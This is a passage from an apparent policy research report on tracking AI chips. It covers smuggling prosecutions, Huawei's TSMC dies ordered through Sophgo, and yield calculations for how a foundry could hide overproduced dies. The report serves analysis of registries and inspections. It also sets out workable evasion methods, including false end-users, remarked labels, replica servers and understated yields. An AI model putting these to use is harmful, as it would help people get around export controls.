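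The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* describes shipping documents in the Houston case that misstated what the goods were and who would receive them. Prosecutors also allege that a US warehouse replaced Nvidia's markings with an invented brand, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. For one order, Hsu told the supplier, Lenovo, that the chips were for an AI company in Thailand. The order was for 2,400 H100s and H200s for $55.6 million, or about $23,000 each, and Commerce Department agents detained the chips when Hsu tried to export them, according to court documents cited by The Wire China.

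The largest case came in March 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* accuses Wally Liaw, a co-founder of an American server maker, of conspiring with Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Willy Sun, a broker. EconoTimes identifies the server maker as Supermicro. Prosecutors allege that the three had a company in Southeast Asia order servers as if for its own use, with false records to support the story, then had the servers repackaged and sent to China. The Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025.

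EconoTimes reports that one of the three defendants, Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts under an agreement dated 12 November 2026 and awaits sentencing in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, and Chang remains at large. Neither Supermicro nor Nvidia is a defendant. Taiwanese prosecutors brought their own case in August 2026, indicting nine people and alleging that 74 of 130 Nvidia B300 servers, a newer type, had entered China.

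In the most recent large case, agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a California technology company, on 1 October 2026. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), prosecutors accuse Lui of using false paperwork and shipments through third countries to move servers worth over $300 million to China. Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, adds that the paperwork allegedly named permitted users and destinations, and that the route ran through Malaysia and Singapore. According to the indictment, the company received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping firms between January and October 2024. Lui faces three counts: conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money.

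These cases mostly resemble counterfeiting by forged documentation, with some remarking in Houston. All of them began with a finished product that an ordinary supplier sold and recorded.

This fits the view that false customers are the main way around the rules at present, but these investigations were unlikely to find anything else. The main charges concern unlicensed exports, and the evidence is largely purchase orders, shipping papers, bank transfers and messages between buyers and sellers. If a foundry secretly made extra chips for a nearby government, there might be no purchase, American export or payment to trace. By contrast, the dies that Huawei obtained from TSMC through a false customer left an order in the foundry's books.

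The Supermicro case also shows how a count can go wrong even when every item has a proper entry. In August 2025, the company's compliance team counted 2,107 servers at the buyer's premises. Prosecutors allege that these were non-working replicas and that the real servers had already gone to China. Such replicas would be crude counterfeits, of the non-working type that Commerce's respondents reported most often among discrete parts. An inspector who switched on a few would have found the problem, so a registry that relied on counting boxes and reading labels would be weaker than one that read each chip's identity electronically.

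Prosecutors have probably caught only a small part of the diversion, too. The main sums in the Houston, Supermicro and Lui cases add up to about $970 million. At the $23,000 per chip in Hsu's order, that would buy roughly 42,000 processors, and probably fewer because servers contain other expensive parts. Tavenner cites an estimate of over 450,000 smuggled chips, more than ten times as many. Even if all $2.5 billion of the Supermicro servers had gone to China, the three cases would account for less than a third of that estimate.

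### A worked example with detection rates

A counterfeit chip enters these records only if somebody examines it and the examination exposes it as counterfeit. If *N* is the number of counterfeit chips, *e* the chance that somebody examines a given chip, and *t* the chance that the examination exposes it, the expected number caught is *N* × *e* × *t*.

Suppose, using invented figures, that sellers put 1,000 remarked chips and 1,000 overproduced chips on the market in one year, and that buyers or laboratories examine 40% of each. Half of the examinations of remarked chips find the altered label. Overproduced chips pass every physical test, so examiners can expose one only by asking the designer whether the chip should exist, and one examination in 400 includes that check.

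| | Remarked | Overproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Chips on the market | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance that somebody examines the chip | 40% | 40% |
| Chance that the examination exposes it | 50% | 0.25% |
| Overall chance of detection | 20% | 0.1% |
| Expected number caught | 200 | 1 |

Remarked and overproduced chips are equally common in this example, but the database contains 200 remarked chips for every overproduced one. An analyst who looked only at the database might conclude that overproduction hardly happens. Dividing each count by its detection rate would give the true ratio, but nobody has a good estimate of the detection rate for overproduced chips.

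A record with no overproduced chips would still be some evidence that they are rare. With a detection rate of 0.1%, the chance of catching none is about 90% if there are 100 on the market (0.999 to the power of 100) and about 37% if there are 1,000. An empty record is therefore about 2.5 times as likely with the lower number, which shouldn't change anyone's mind very much. For remarked chips, with a detection rate of 20%, the chance of catching none out of 100 would be about one in five billion.

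The calculation treats each chip as a separate chance of discovery. But chips travel in batches, so one check could expose hundreds of them, and years could also pass with no discoveries. For a given number of chips, this makes it more likely that none are found, so finding none is weaker evidence that few exist.

The near-absence of overruns in the Commerce survey is stronger evidence that they are rare than ERAI's lack of a figure, because manufacturers supplied most of the survey's incidents and can best recognize a surplus. But manufacturers mainly learned about counterfeits when customers complained about bad parts or returned them, and a customer whose overproduced chip works well has no reason to do either. The detection rate for clones probably lies between those for remarked and overproduced chips, since a copy from another factory may differ slightly from the original.

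AI processors could be easier to check than the parts in these surveys. A buyer could check whether a surplus H100 had a valid device certificate by requesting it from the chip. If most buyers did this, the detection rate for chips without a valid certificate could be close to 100%, and a lack of reported cases would be good evidence that few were on sale. It would reveal very little about surplus chips with valid keys, or about chips in a closed government facility, where nobody with a reason to report them would run the check.

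## Case investigations: Huawei's dies at TSMC and earlier factory overruns

The Huawei case begins at the foundry, unlike the prosecutions over Nvidia hardware. TSMC made millions of AI dies that ended up with Huawei, which US rules had cut off from TSMC in 2020. The US government apparently found out only after a research firm took apart one of Huawei's processors. This is the closest public case to an unregistered AI chip, though no one has shown that it involved secret production or a stolen design.

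### From the 2020 cut-off to Sophgo's blacklisting

Huawei, best known for phones and telecommunications equipment, also designs AI processors under the name Ascend. It launched the Ascend 910 in 2019, and TSMC made the main die. That year, the US government put Huawei on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, and in 2020 it blocked the company from getting chips made with US technology or software (Fortune, 2024). TSMC's factories use American equipment, so TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders. It says its last shipment to Huawei was in mid-September 2020.

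The timing was bad for Huawei. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, the Chinese government had told its agencies and many state-owned companies to replace foreign technology within three years, and Huawei was preparing to sell them AI chips from TSMC. Huawei couldn't meet the demand, and Nvidia benefited.

Huawei's next AI processor was the Ascend 910B, and most observers assumed that SMIC, China's largest foundry, was making it. According to earlier reports, Huawei also tried to have the 910B made at TSMC, which discovered the plan and refused. Tom's Hardware repeated this account in October 2024 in *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC* and judged it impossible to sneak such a complex design past TSMC through an intermediary.

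Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) cites people familiar with the work who said that TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to study them, had opened at least one Huawei 910B and found a TSMC die inside. The analysts could identify the foundry from the structures on the die. heise online's *Mystery surrounding TSMC chips in Huawei accelerators* reports that they matched the main die to N7HPC, a version of TSMC's 7-nanometre process for chips that run at high speed. The package resembled TSMC's CoWoS, but the analysts suspected it was a Chinese copy, so TSMC had probably supplied bare dies that somebody else packaged.

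Heise online's *Surprise* set out three explanations that were possible at first. Huawei could have been using dies it had bought before the cut-off. TSMC could still have been making them for Huawei, directly or through other companies. Or SMIC could have copied TSMC's process more exactly than anyone expected, in which case TSMC was not involved.

Evidence soon suggested that the order had gone through another company. In October 2024, TSMC told the US and Taiwanese authorities that one type of chip it made for a customer might have been diverted to a restricted company. TSMC's annual report for 2025 confirms the disclosure but doesn't name the customer. Reuters' sources identified it as Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer with ties to Bitmain, which makes cryptocurrency-mining machines. They said the die matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo.

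Shilov reports in *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments* that Sophgo denied any involvement, saying it obeyed the law and had no direct business links with Huawei. Sophgo also sent TSMC a report on an internal investigation, which it said had cleared the company. Huawei said it had never launched a 910B.

Despite both denials, the Commerce Department told TSMC in November to stop supplying Chinese customers with chips of 7 nanometres or finer that could be used for AI. In January 2025 it also put Sophgo on the same blacklist as Huawei, Taiwan News reports.

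A second set of teardowns came in 2025. TechInsights (2025) announced in August that it had analysed the newer Ascend 910C. In October it said TSMC had made the dies in multiple samples, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). TSMC replied that the die was the one TechInsights had examined a year earlier, and that TSMC had stopped making and selling it. Huawei was apparently still using up its stock of them.

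The evidence is stronger for some steps than for others. TSMC almost certainly made the dies, since both the teardowns and the company's own statements support this. An unnamed Taiwanese official also told *The New York Times* that the chips had reached Huawei. The evidence for Sophgo's role consists of anonymous sources, TSMC's decision to cut off Sophgo, and the blacklisting. That is a good deal of evidence, but no court has tested it, and Sophgo's internal report is not public.

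### How many dies, and how many chips they make

CSIS puts the number at more than 2 million dies. Unnamed government officials gave the think tank this figure and said that Huawei had all of the dies. CSIS adds the caveat "if true".

The higher estimate comes from SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on the chip industry. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) put the total at 2.9 million dies and said that Huawei had bought about $500 million worth of 7-nanometre wafers through Sophgo. SemiAnalysis bases its estimates of Ascend production on its own industry data and has not openly published the calculation behind the 2.9 million. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, gave Reuters a similar figure of nearly 3 million chips that matched Sophgo's design and had probably gone to Huawei.

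The $500 million figure is harder to assess. Reuters had already reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. The law allows penalties of up to twice the value of the transactions, so $1 billion would be the maximum for $500 million in transactions. SemiAnalysis mentions both the penalty and the ratio, so it may have worked backwards from the reported penalty, or both figures may come from the same people. The two figures therefore shouldn't count as independent evidence.

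If 2.9 million dies cost $500 million, each cost about $172. A 910C contains two, so its main silicon would have cost about $345 at the foundry, before memory, packaging and whatever Sophgo charged. In the Houston smuggling case, finished Nvidia chips cost about $23,000 each. That price includes memory, packaging and a large profit, but the difference shows why a company able to package its own chips might prefer to buy dies.

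According to CSIS, each 910C takes two dies, and industry sources told the think tank that about 75% of 910Cs survived packaging. The number of finished chips is therefore half the number of dies, multiplied by 0.75. CSIS adds that a 910C delivers roughly 60% of the performance of an Nvidia H100 when running AI models.

| Estimate | Dies | Pairs of dies | 910Cs that survive packaging | Equivalent in H100s, for running models |
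|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | 2 million | 1 million | 750,000 | 450,000 |
| SemiAnalysis | 2.9 million | 1.45 million | About 1.09 million | About 650,000 |

The table assumes that Huawei puts every die into a 910C and has enough memory for them all, although SemiAnalysis considers memory Huawei's main bottleneck. It also assumes that packaging doesn't improve. Each increase of five percentage points in the packaging survival rate would add 50,000 chips to the lower estimate and 72,500 to the higher one.

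In practice, Huawei used some of the dies in 910Bs, which take one each, while 910Cs take two. Patel and colleagues calculate that 2.9 million dies are enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs. That uses every die (800,000 + 2 × 1.05 million = 2.9 million), so it doesn't allow for packaging losses. If a quarter of the 910Cs failed, about 790,000 would be left, plus the 910Bs that survived.

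Sources also disagree about how many dies a 910C contains and who made them. CSIS and SemiAnalysis both count two dies per chip. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* argued that CSIS had misunderstood the product line. It said that a 910C has only one main die, that SMIC makes the dies for both the 910B and the 910C, and that the dies from TSMC belong to the original Ascend 910. With one die per chip, CSIS's 2 million dies would make 1.5 million chips at the same survival rate. But TechInsights later found TSMC dies in several 910Cs, and TSMC did not dispute it, so at least the claim that TSMC's dies are not used in the 910C looks wrong.

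Even the lower estimate is large for this subject. One customer's orders at one foundry may have supplied about as much capacity for running models as all the smuggled chips in the estimate Tavenner cites, though the 910C is much less attractive for training models.

### A false customer, known to the foundry and unknown to the regulator

By all public accounts, TSMC made the dies its customer ordered, recorded them in its books and was paid. There is no sign of overproduction. CSIS estimates that about 80 of these dies fit on a wafer, so 2 million dies would need 25,000 wafers and 2.9 million would need 36,250, even if every die worked. It would be very hard to run that many wafers without a customer, a bill or an entry in the production schedule.

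Cloning doesn't describe this case either. TechSpot, citing Reuters, reports that Huawei gave its designs to Sophgo, which gave them to TSMC. If so, the design's owner authorized the copies, and only the customer's identity, and perhaps the description of the chip, was false.

Sophgo, the intermediary, designed its own AI chips for tasks such as video analysis and was also developing general processors. American politicians often call it a shell, which is misleading. A letter from the Senate Banking Committee refers to an "intermediary shell entity", and the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026) calls Sophgo a "front company". As a chip designer with real products, Sophgo had an obvious reason to order advanced dies from TSMC, whereas an empty company would have had to invent one. Sophgo would have passed a check that only tested whether it was a real business.

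It's less clear why TSMC accepted the order. Sophgo was openly Chinese, and since October 2022 US rules had restricted certain advanced AI chips for every customer in China, so hiding Huawei's name shouldn't have been enough. Heim thinks TSMC should not have made chips designed for AI for any company headquartered in China. TSMC had also made the original Ascend 910, which the new chip reportedly resembled closely, so in principle its engineers could have compared the two layouts.

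TSMC has said, in general terms, that a foundry sees little of what happens to its customers' products and may be unable to verify the features that decide whether export controls apply. This is plausible for some features, since a foundry receives a layout and does not normally run the customer's software. It is less convincing for a very large die that looks like one the foundry used to make. Nobody has published what Sophgo told TSMC about the chip's performance. Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules*, reports that under a recent US rule, foundries can no longer rely on the customer's specifications to determine a design's performance, which suggests that such descriptions were a weak point.

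Whether these dies count as unregistered depends on what the registry records. TSMC knew how many it had made and Huawei presumably knew how many it had received, but the US government knew neither number. If a registry had recorded every large die as it left the foundry, it would have listed all of these under Sophgo's name, and inspectors could have asked Sophgo to show them the dies. A registry that recorded finished AI chips at first sale might have listed none, because the packaging seems to have happened in China and Huawei had no reason to report it.

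Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, describe a "die bank", a stock of TSMC dies that Huawei drew on through 2024 and 2025 while SMIC expanded. In September 2025 they expected it to last up to another nine months. An authority that counted only finished chips would have missed most of this stock for a year or more after the dies left the foundry.

The Huawei case therefore favours the rival view, that false customers are the better guide to how authorities lose track of AI chips, and gives no support to overproduction or cloning. It does blur the line between diverted and unrecorded chips, because TSMC recorded the dies under the wrong name and the regulator had no record of them. The case for overproduction and cloning now has to rest on chips that are also missing from the foundry's honest records, which the Huawei dies were not.

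Huawei's dies at TSMC resemble authorized but undeclared production, which is not among the seven counterfeit types. Hardware metering would not have been an obstacle, because Huawei owned the design and wanted every die.

The teardown succeeded because TSMC was not supposed to be making anything for Huawei, so signs of TSMC's process in a Huawei product were evidence that something was wrong. The same test would not work on most overproduced chips. For example, finding signs of TSMC's process in an Nvidia processor would not show that the chip was overproduced, since TSMC makes Nvidia's dies anyway.

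Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis describe a similar disguise for memory. They report that intermediaries packaged restricted high-bandwidth memory with a cheap logic die so that it could legally enter China as part of a finished chip. Buyers could then remove the memory by melting the solder, which the analysts think was deliberately weak. This case is closer to one of the seven types, recycling, although the parts were new and the product around them was made mainly to get them through customs. SemiAnalysis inferred part of this from a distributor's sudden rise in revenue, and later said it thought the trade had stopped.

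The firm also believes that Huawei still gets chips from TSMC through shell companies. The suspected products are network switches and a processor for ordinary servers, not AI dies. Patel and colleagues do not name the shell companies, but if they are right, these companies are more false customers.

### What happened to the billion-dollar penalty

In April 2025, Reuters cited two anonymous people familiar with the matter who said TSMC could have to pay $1 billion or more to settle the US investigation (republished in the South China Morning Post as *TSMC could face US$1 billion fine over chip*). The Commerce Department had not yet taken formal action. It normally starts by sending the company a proposed charging letter that lists the alleged violations, the value of the transactions and a proposed penalty. The company then has 30 days to respond.

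Some accounts soon reported the possible fine as fact. That same month, SemiAnalysis wrote that TSMC "is being fined $1 billion", and the think tank IFP wrote that a fine of that size "is being assessed". By the time of the 910C teardown, Notebookcheck wrote that TSMC "got fined $1 billion".

There is no public record of such a fine as of early December 2026. In December 2025, the chairman of the House committee praised the Commerce Department for "holding TSMC accountable" for nearly three million chips (House Select Committee on China, 2025), which could refer to a penalty but doesn't name one. In February 2026, the equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million over shipments to SMIC. Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026) calls this the second-highest penalty in the history of the department's export control agency,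 the Bureau of Industry and Security. The highest is the $300 million that the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay in 2023, which BusinessWorld's *TSMC could face $1 billion or more fine from US probe* also mentions. If TSMC had paid $1 billion by then, the Applied Materials penalty would have ranked third.

TSMC's annual report for 2025, published in 2026, supports the same conclusion. In it, TSMC says it has been cooperating with the authorities' requests for information since October 2024, and the only material legal proceeding it lists is a patent dispute. A company can be under investigation without listing the investigation as a legal proceeding, so the case may well be open, but a billion-dollar settlement would be hard to leave out.

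The final penalty would not have to be $1 billion. Applied Materials paid the legal maximum, which was twice the value of about $126 million in shipments. BIS (2026) announced in June that the German company Bosch would pay $36 million for sending Huawei about $72 million worth of products, or half their value. At those two ratios, the penalty for $500 million in wafers would be between $250 million and $1 billion. The lack of a penalty is not strong evidence about whether the dies exist, but it means the government has not published its own account of the orders, the quantities or what TSMC knew. A settlement would probably include such an account.

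### Irregular memory cards and a cloned USB chip

Documented factory overruns are rare even in ordinary electronics. Andrew "bunnie" Huang, an American hardware engineer, described the best-known suspected case in a 2010 blog post, *On MicroSD Problems*. He was overseeing production in China of the Chumby One, a small internet-connected device that stored its software on a microSD card. One batch of Kingston-branded cards was failing unusually often.

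Huang compared the irregular cards with other Kingston cards and with samples from the electronics markets in Shenzhen. The lot code on the irregular cards seemed to come from the same stencil as the logo, although a lot code is supposed to change between batches. Their computer-readable identity data included suspiciously low serial numbers, and the manufacturer codes looked as if somebody had filled in the fields without understanding them. Huang then dissolved the packaging of several cards to look at the silicon, and found that the irregular card contained real Toshiba flash memory.

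Huang suggested that the cards came from a "ghost shift", in which a rogue worker at a legitimate factory runs the machines after hours, perhaps with lower-grade memory, and does not record the output. This would explain how cards with real silicon and convincing packages could have careless serial numbers. The explanation remained a conjecture because Huang had no production log, witness or count of extra cards, and a badly configured official run could have left some of the same signs.

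If there was a ghost shift, the overproduction happened at the packaging stage. Toshiba would have counted the memory dies when it made or scrapped them, and only the finished cards would have been missing from Kingston's records. Huang investigated only because the cards failed, so a more careful ghost shift might have gone unnoticed.

Clones are easier to prove because an investigator can compare two dies. In *FTDI FT232RL: real vs fake* (2014), the chip-photography site Zeptobars examined a copy of the FT232RL, a chip from the Scottish company FTDI that connects simple devices to a computer's USB port. Zeptobars dissolved the packages of a genuine chip and a suspect one with the same markings, and found that the dies had completely different layouts. The genuine chip used circuits built for the job, while the fake was a small general-purpose processor running a program that imitated FTDI's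 chip well enough to work with FTDI's driver software.

The cloner had copied what the chip did, so it did not need to steal the layout. That is practical for a simple converter but much less so for an AI processor, because imitating its behaviour at competitive speed would amount to designing a new chip. The clones also depended on FTDI's software, which gave the company some power over them. Later in 2014, FTDI released a driver update that changed the identity number stored in many of the clones, so that computers stopped recognizing them. It withdrew the update after users complained that their devices had stopped working through no fault of their own. A designer of AI chips could likewise make its software refuse unknown devices, though a government with a large stock of clones could write its own software or keep using an old version.

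No public source documents an overrun of an AI chip at a contract foundry. The Huawei dies were a paid order, though they are sometimes described in ways that suggest an overrun. The lack of reports is some evidence that large overruns haven't happened, since tens of thousands of unexplained wafers would involve many people and a lot of scarce factory time. It is much weaker evidence against overruns of a few hundred wafers or false breakage figures from a packager, which would be far easier to hide.

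## Production estimates: how many overproduced or cloned dies could go uncounted

How large an overrun could go unnoticed depends on how well an outsider can check the foundry's production figures. The number of good dies is the number of wafers, times the dies per wafer, times the share of dies that work. A dishonest foundry could misstate any of these figures, and the share of working dies is the hardest to check.

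### Dies on a wafer

A short formula gives the approximate number of whole dies that fit on a round wafer:

dies per wafer = πd²/(4S) − πd/√(2S)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and S is the area of one die. The first term is the wafer's area divided by S. The second term is the wafer's circumference divided by the diagonal of a square die, and it allows for the incomplete dies around the edge. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End Co-Design of Neural Network Processors* (Du, Huang and Zardini, 2026) uses the same formula to estimate what AI processors cost to make.

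The processor die in an H100 is 814 mm². For a 300 mm wafer, the first term is 86.8 and the second is 23.4, which leaves about 63 dies. Few chips have larger dies, because the machines that print the patterns can expose only a limited area at once. *CATCH* (2025), which describes a tool for estimating chip costs, puts the standard limit at 33 × 26 mm, or 858 mm².

The formula ignores the gaps that the saw needs between dies, the unusable rim of the wafer and the die's shape. *Investigation of gross die per wafer formulas* (de Vries, 2005) compares several such formulas with exact counts and derives coefficients that make them more accurate. An error of just one die per wafer adds up to 10,000 dies over 10,000 wafers. AnySilicon, an industry website, recommends getting the final figure from the foundry, but this is little help to an inspector who doubts the foundry's figures. The inspector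 can instead count the dies on a finished wafer, since the arrangement is normally the same on every wafer of a given product.

### The share of dies that work

The simplest model of yield is Y = e^(−AD), where A is the die's area in square centimetres and D is the average number of serious defects per square centimetre. It assumes that defects land at random and that a single one ruins a die. *Simultaneous Multi-die Floorplanning and Technology Assignment* (2025) gives 0.09 defects per cm² as an example for a 7-nanometre process. At that density, 814 mm² dies would have an average of 0.73 defects each, and 48% would have none.

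Defects reduce the yield of large dies more than that of small ones. Lecture slides from WPI, an American engineering university, compare two wafers with about the same number of defects. The defects ruin seven of 13 large dies on one wafer, for a yield of 46%, and eight of 68 small dies on the other, for a yield of 88%.

But a defective die is not always scrap, because designers often sell AI chips with faulty cores switched off. *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026) therefore models the yield of each core, and then the number of working cores per chip.

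Accepting dies with some faulty cores can greatly increase the yield. Suppose that identical cores cover 90% of the die and that the designer accepts any die on which no more than a tenth of the cores are faulty. With less than one defect per die on average, almost no die would exceed that limit. Only defects in the remaining 10% of the area would be fatal, and the yield would be about 93% instead of 48%. Real yields would be lower because some dies fail for other reasons, such as running too slowly or using too much power. An inspector therefore needs to know the designer's acceptance rules to interpret the yield a foundry reports.

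### One percentage point on 10,000 wafers

Ten thousand wafers with 63 dies each make 630,000 dies. If 60% of them work, the foundry has 378,000 good dies. If it reports a yield of 59%, it can keep 6,300 good dies and list them as scrap. To get as many good dies from secret wafers, it would have to run about 167 of them, or 1.7% more wafers than it declared.

Chance would not explain a shortfall of that size. If each die fails independently, the standard deviation of the number of good dies is √(630,000 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 390, and the missing 6,300 dies are 16 times that.

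This test only works if the inspector knows that the true yield is 60%. An inspector who has only the foundry's figures would see a reported yield of 59% and 371,700 good dies, which agree perfectly. A steady bias is therefore a bigger problem than random variation, especially in longer runs, because the bias grows in proportion to the number of wafers while the random variation grows only with the square root of that number. On 100 wafers, one percentage point of yield is 63 dies and the standard deviation is 39.

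Typical defect densities would give the inspector far too rough a prediction of the yield. Du and colleagues give ranges for three older processes. For the newest, 28-nanometre, the range is 0.03 to 0.05 defects per cm², which gives yields from about 68% to 79% for an 814 mm² die. Over 10,000 wafers, that is a difference of about 74,000 dies, so a foundry could hide ten times as many dies as in the example and still report a believable yield.

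It would be better to examine the failed dies themselves. In the example, the foundry reports 258,300 failed dies, of which 6,300 (2.4%) work. If the foundry has to keep its rejects and record where each one sat on its wafer, the inspector can ask to see a random sample. A sample of 94 dies has a 90% chance of including at least one of the 6,300, by the same formula that gives the number of listed chips to check in a data centre. If the foundry has already packaged that die, it can't show it to the inspector, and if it still has the die, the die will pass a new test.

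This works only if the foundry can't crush its rejects before anyone sees them, or substitute broken dies from somewhere else. Each reject would need an identifier, such as a mark on the silicon, that the inspector could read even though the die had failed.

### When defects cluster

Real defects tend to cluster. A scratch can ruin a row of neighbouring dies, and a badly adjusted machine can spoil a whole batch of wafers. Engineers often account for this with the model Y = (1 + AD/α)^(−α), in which a smaller α means more clustering. When α is very large, the result is almost the same as in the simple model.

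For the same number of defects, clustering raises the average yield, because more defects land on dies that others have already ruined. The 7-nanometre example above uses an α of 10, which raises the yield from 48% to 49%. With an α of 2, the yield would be 54%.

Clustering also makes the totals less predictable, which matters more to the inspector. Suppose the yields of individual wafers vary around 60% with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. Over 10,000 wafers, the standard deviation of the total rises from 390 good dies to about 740. Foundries move wafers in carriers that hold 25. If all the wafers in a carrier have the same yield, the standard deviation is about 3,200, and the missing 6,300 dies are only two standard deviations. Few inspectors would accuse a company of fraud on that evidence, even if they knew its long-run yield.

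The error could be even larger. The calculation by Du and colleagues applies one defect density to every wafer in a run, so the errors don't average out at all. A foundry with a genuine month-long problem would look much like one that was hiding dies.

Clustering doesn't weaken the check on individual rejects, because that check compares a die with the foundry's record of it. Clustering might even help expose cheating. Genuine failures often form patches or rings on a wafer, so false ones scattered at random could look out of place, though a careful foundry would put its false failures next to real ones.

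### Wafers, masks and test records

The inspector can also compare the number of declared chips with records of what the foundry bought and used. Most of these records are more useful for detecting secret wafers than falsely reported yields.

| Record | Could it expose secret extra wafers? | Could it expose an understated yield? |
|---|---|---|
| Blank wafers bought and started | Yes, if the overrun is large | No |
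| Use of the masks | Yes | No |
| Test records | Yes, if the foundry tests the extra wafers on the same machines | Yes, if the inspector gets the raw measurements |
| Packaging slots | Yes, if a known packager finishes the chips | Yes, under the same condition |
| Memory stacks | Yes, if the chips use memory from a known supplier | Yes, under the same condition |

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists silicon wafers among the materials that governments could control to restrict chip production. Counting blank wafers is much less useful for finding a small overrun, because a discrepancy of 167 wafers wouldn't stand out at a large foundry. Such a foundry processes the equivalent of more than a million wafers a month for all its customers, and it breaks some and uses others to test its machines.

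Counting exposures per mask is more specific, because each mask set belongs to one product. An 814 mm² die nearly fills the area a printing machine can expose at once, so the machine prints these dies one at a time. Each wafer needs about 63 exposures per layer, so 167 extra wafers would need more than 10,000 extra exposures with each mask in the set. The foundry could secretly have a second set of masks made, but it would still need time on the machines, which keep logs. If a foundry lies only about yield, its mask records would be correct, because it printed exactly the wafers it declared.

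Test records are the most useful evidence for detecting a false yield. The tester produces a map of each wafer with a code for every die, showing whether it passed and, if not, how it failed. Someone hiding a good die could easily change its code, but would also have to make the raw measurements look like those of a faulty chip. Some test programs stop at the first serious failure, and under such a program, a reject that took as long to test as a good die would be suspicious.

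The foundry holds all of these records first. An inspector who gets copies directly from the machines is much better protected against falsified records than one who receives a spreadsheet at the end of the year. The designer's copy of the test results would also help, if the designer isn't part of the scheme.

### Why spare dies are not finished chips

A foundry with 6,300 spare H100 dies would still have to package them and find memory. An 80-gigabyte H100 uses five stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so the foundry would need 31,500 stacks. Only Nvidia's three suppliers make this memory in large quantities for Western chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, no alternative matches TSMC's CoWoS packaging in scale or yield.

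Huawei's experience shows how much memory can limit production. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimated that China had obtained 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs at about eight stacks each. Huawei had millions of dies from TSMC and was getting more from SMIC. The analysts expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, but they thought Huawei would ship only 805,000 Ascend chips that year because it lacked memory for more.

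Their forecast for 2026 was more extreme. They expected the foreign memory to run out, leaving Huawei to rely on CXMT, a Chinese memory maker. They thought CXMT could produce about two million stacks, enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They thought Huawei could make more than five million if it had unlimited memory. Better Chinese memory production or more smuggling would change these forecasts. But if they were roughly right, another 100,000 dies would have added no finished chips.

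Memory is therefore a useful second count for an inspector, because a foundry that hides dies would also have to hide the memory purchases. But buyers can stockpile memory before anyone starts counting. Patel and colleagues say that Samsung sent seven million stacks to China in the month between the announcement of US controls in December 2024 and their enforcement. A chip designer could also use slower types of memory, which the analysts consider unsuitable for leading language models but which might be good enough for other work. That would require a different chip, so it wouldn't help a foundry with spare copies of an existing die.

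A dishonest packager could get around the problem more easily by lying about the final test, for which the WPI slides use an example yield of 95%. If it assembles 378,000 chips and overstates its losses at this stage by one percentage point, it can keep 3,780 finished chips with their memory attached. The memory accounts would still balance, because the packager would write off the memory stacks along with the chips. False losses at final test may therefore be a greater danger than false losses on the wafer, even though they involve fewer dies. A similar remedy would be for an inspector to ask to see the failed packages.

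A few thousand chips might also be easy to hide once they were running. Koopmanschap and Barten write that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. All 6,300 chips in the example would fit in a data centre below that size.

Large numbers would be much harder to conceal. Epoch AI counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. If each contained a single die, and foundries had consistently reported a yield of 59% when the true yield was 60%, they would have hidden about 340,000 dies, not far below the estimated 450,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. But at five stacks each, those dies would need 1.7 million stacks of memory, and someone would have to keep up the deception for years. Hiding a few thousand chips seems feasible on paper, but hiding a few hundred thousand would probably also require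 help from a memory maker or a packager.

### Whether a foundry would overproduce

A contract foundry has good commercial reasons not to secretly make and sell extra copies of its customers' chips. At $23,000 each, the price in one of the American smuggling cases, 6,300 finished chips would sell for about $145 million. TSMC's revenue is more than $100 billion a year, all of it dependent on customers who trust the company with their designs. If Nvidia or Apple caught TSMC secretly selling their chips, it could easily lose a hundred times what it had gained.

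The foundry would also have a fair chance of getting caught. Large customers visit the factory and employ engineers to investigate low yields. Those engineers might come to the factory if the foundry reported a false yield of 59%. Packaging is another obstacle as long as it is scarce, because every slot the foundry uses for a secret chip is one it can't sell to a waiting customer.

Signed firmware would stop overproduction only if the designer tied each copy to an individual chip or built a lock into the silicon. Firmware is the basic software that a chip needs to start up, and a chip can check the designer's signature on it to confirm that nobody has altered it. But the same signed file often works on every chip of a given model, including surplus ones.

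Most of these arguments no longer hold if a government wants the chips. It could order a foundry to run the extra wafers, pay for them, forbid the staff to talk about it and keep the chips for its own use. It might also be able to defeat software controls. Scher and Thiergart think a firmware update might make current AI chips depend on renewable operating licences, but they think this is very unlikely to be secure against a state.

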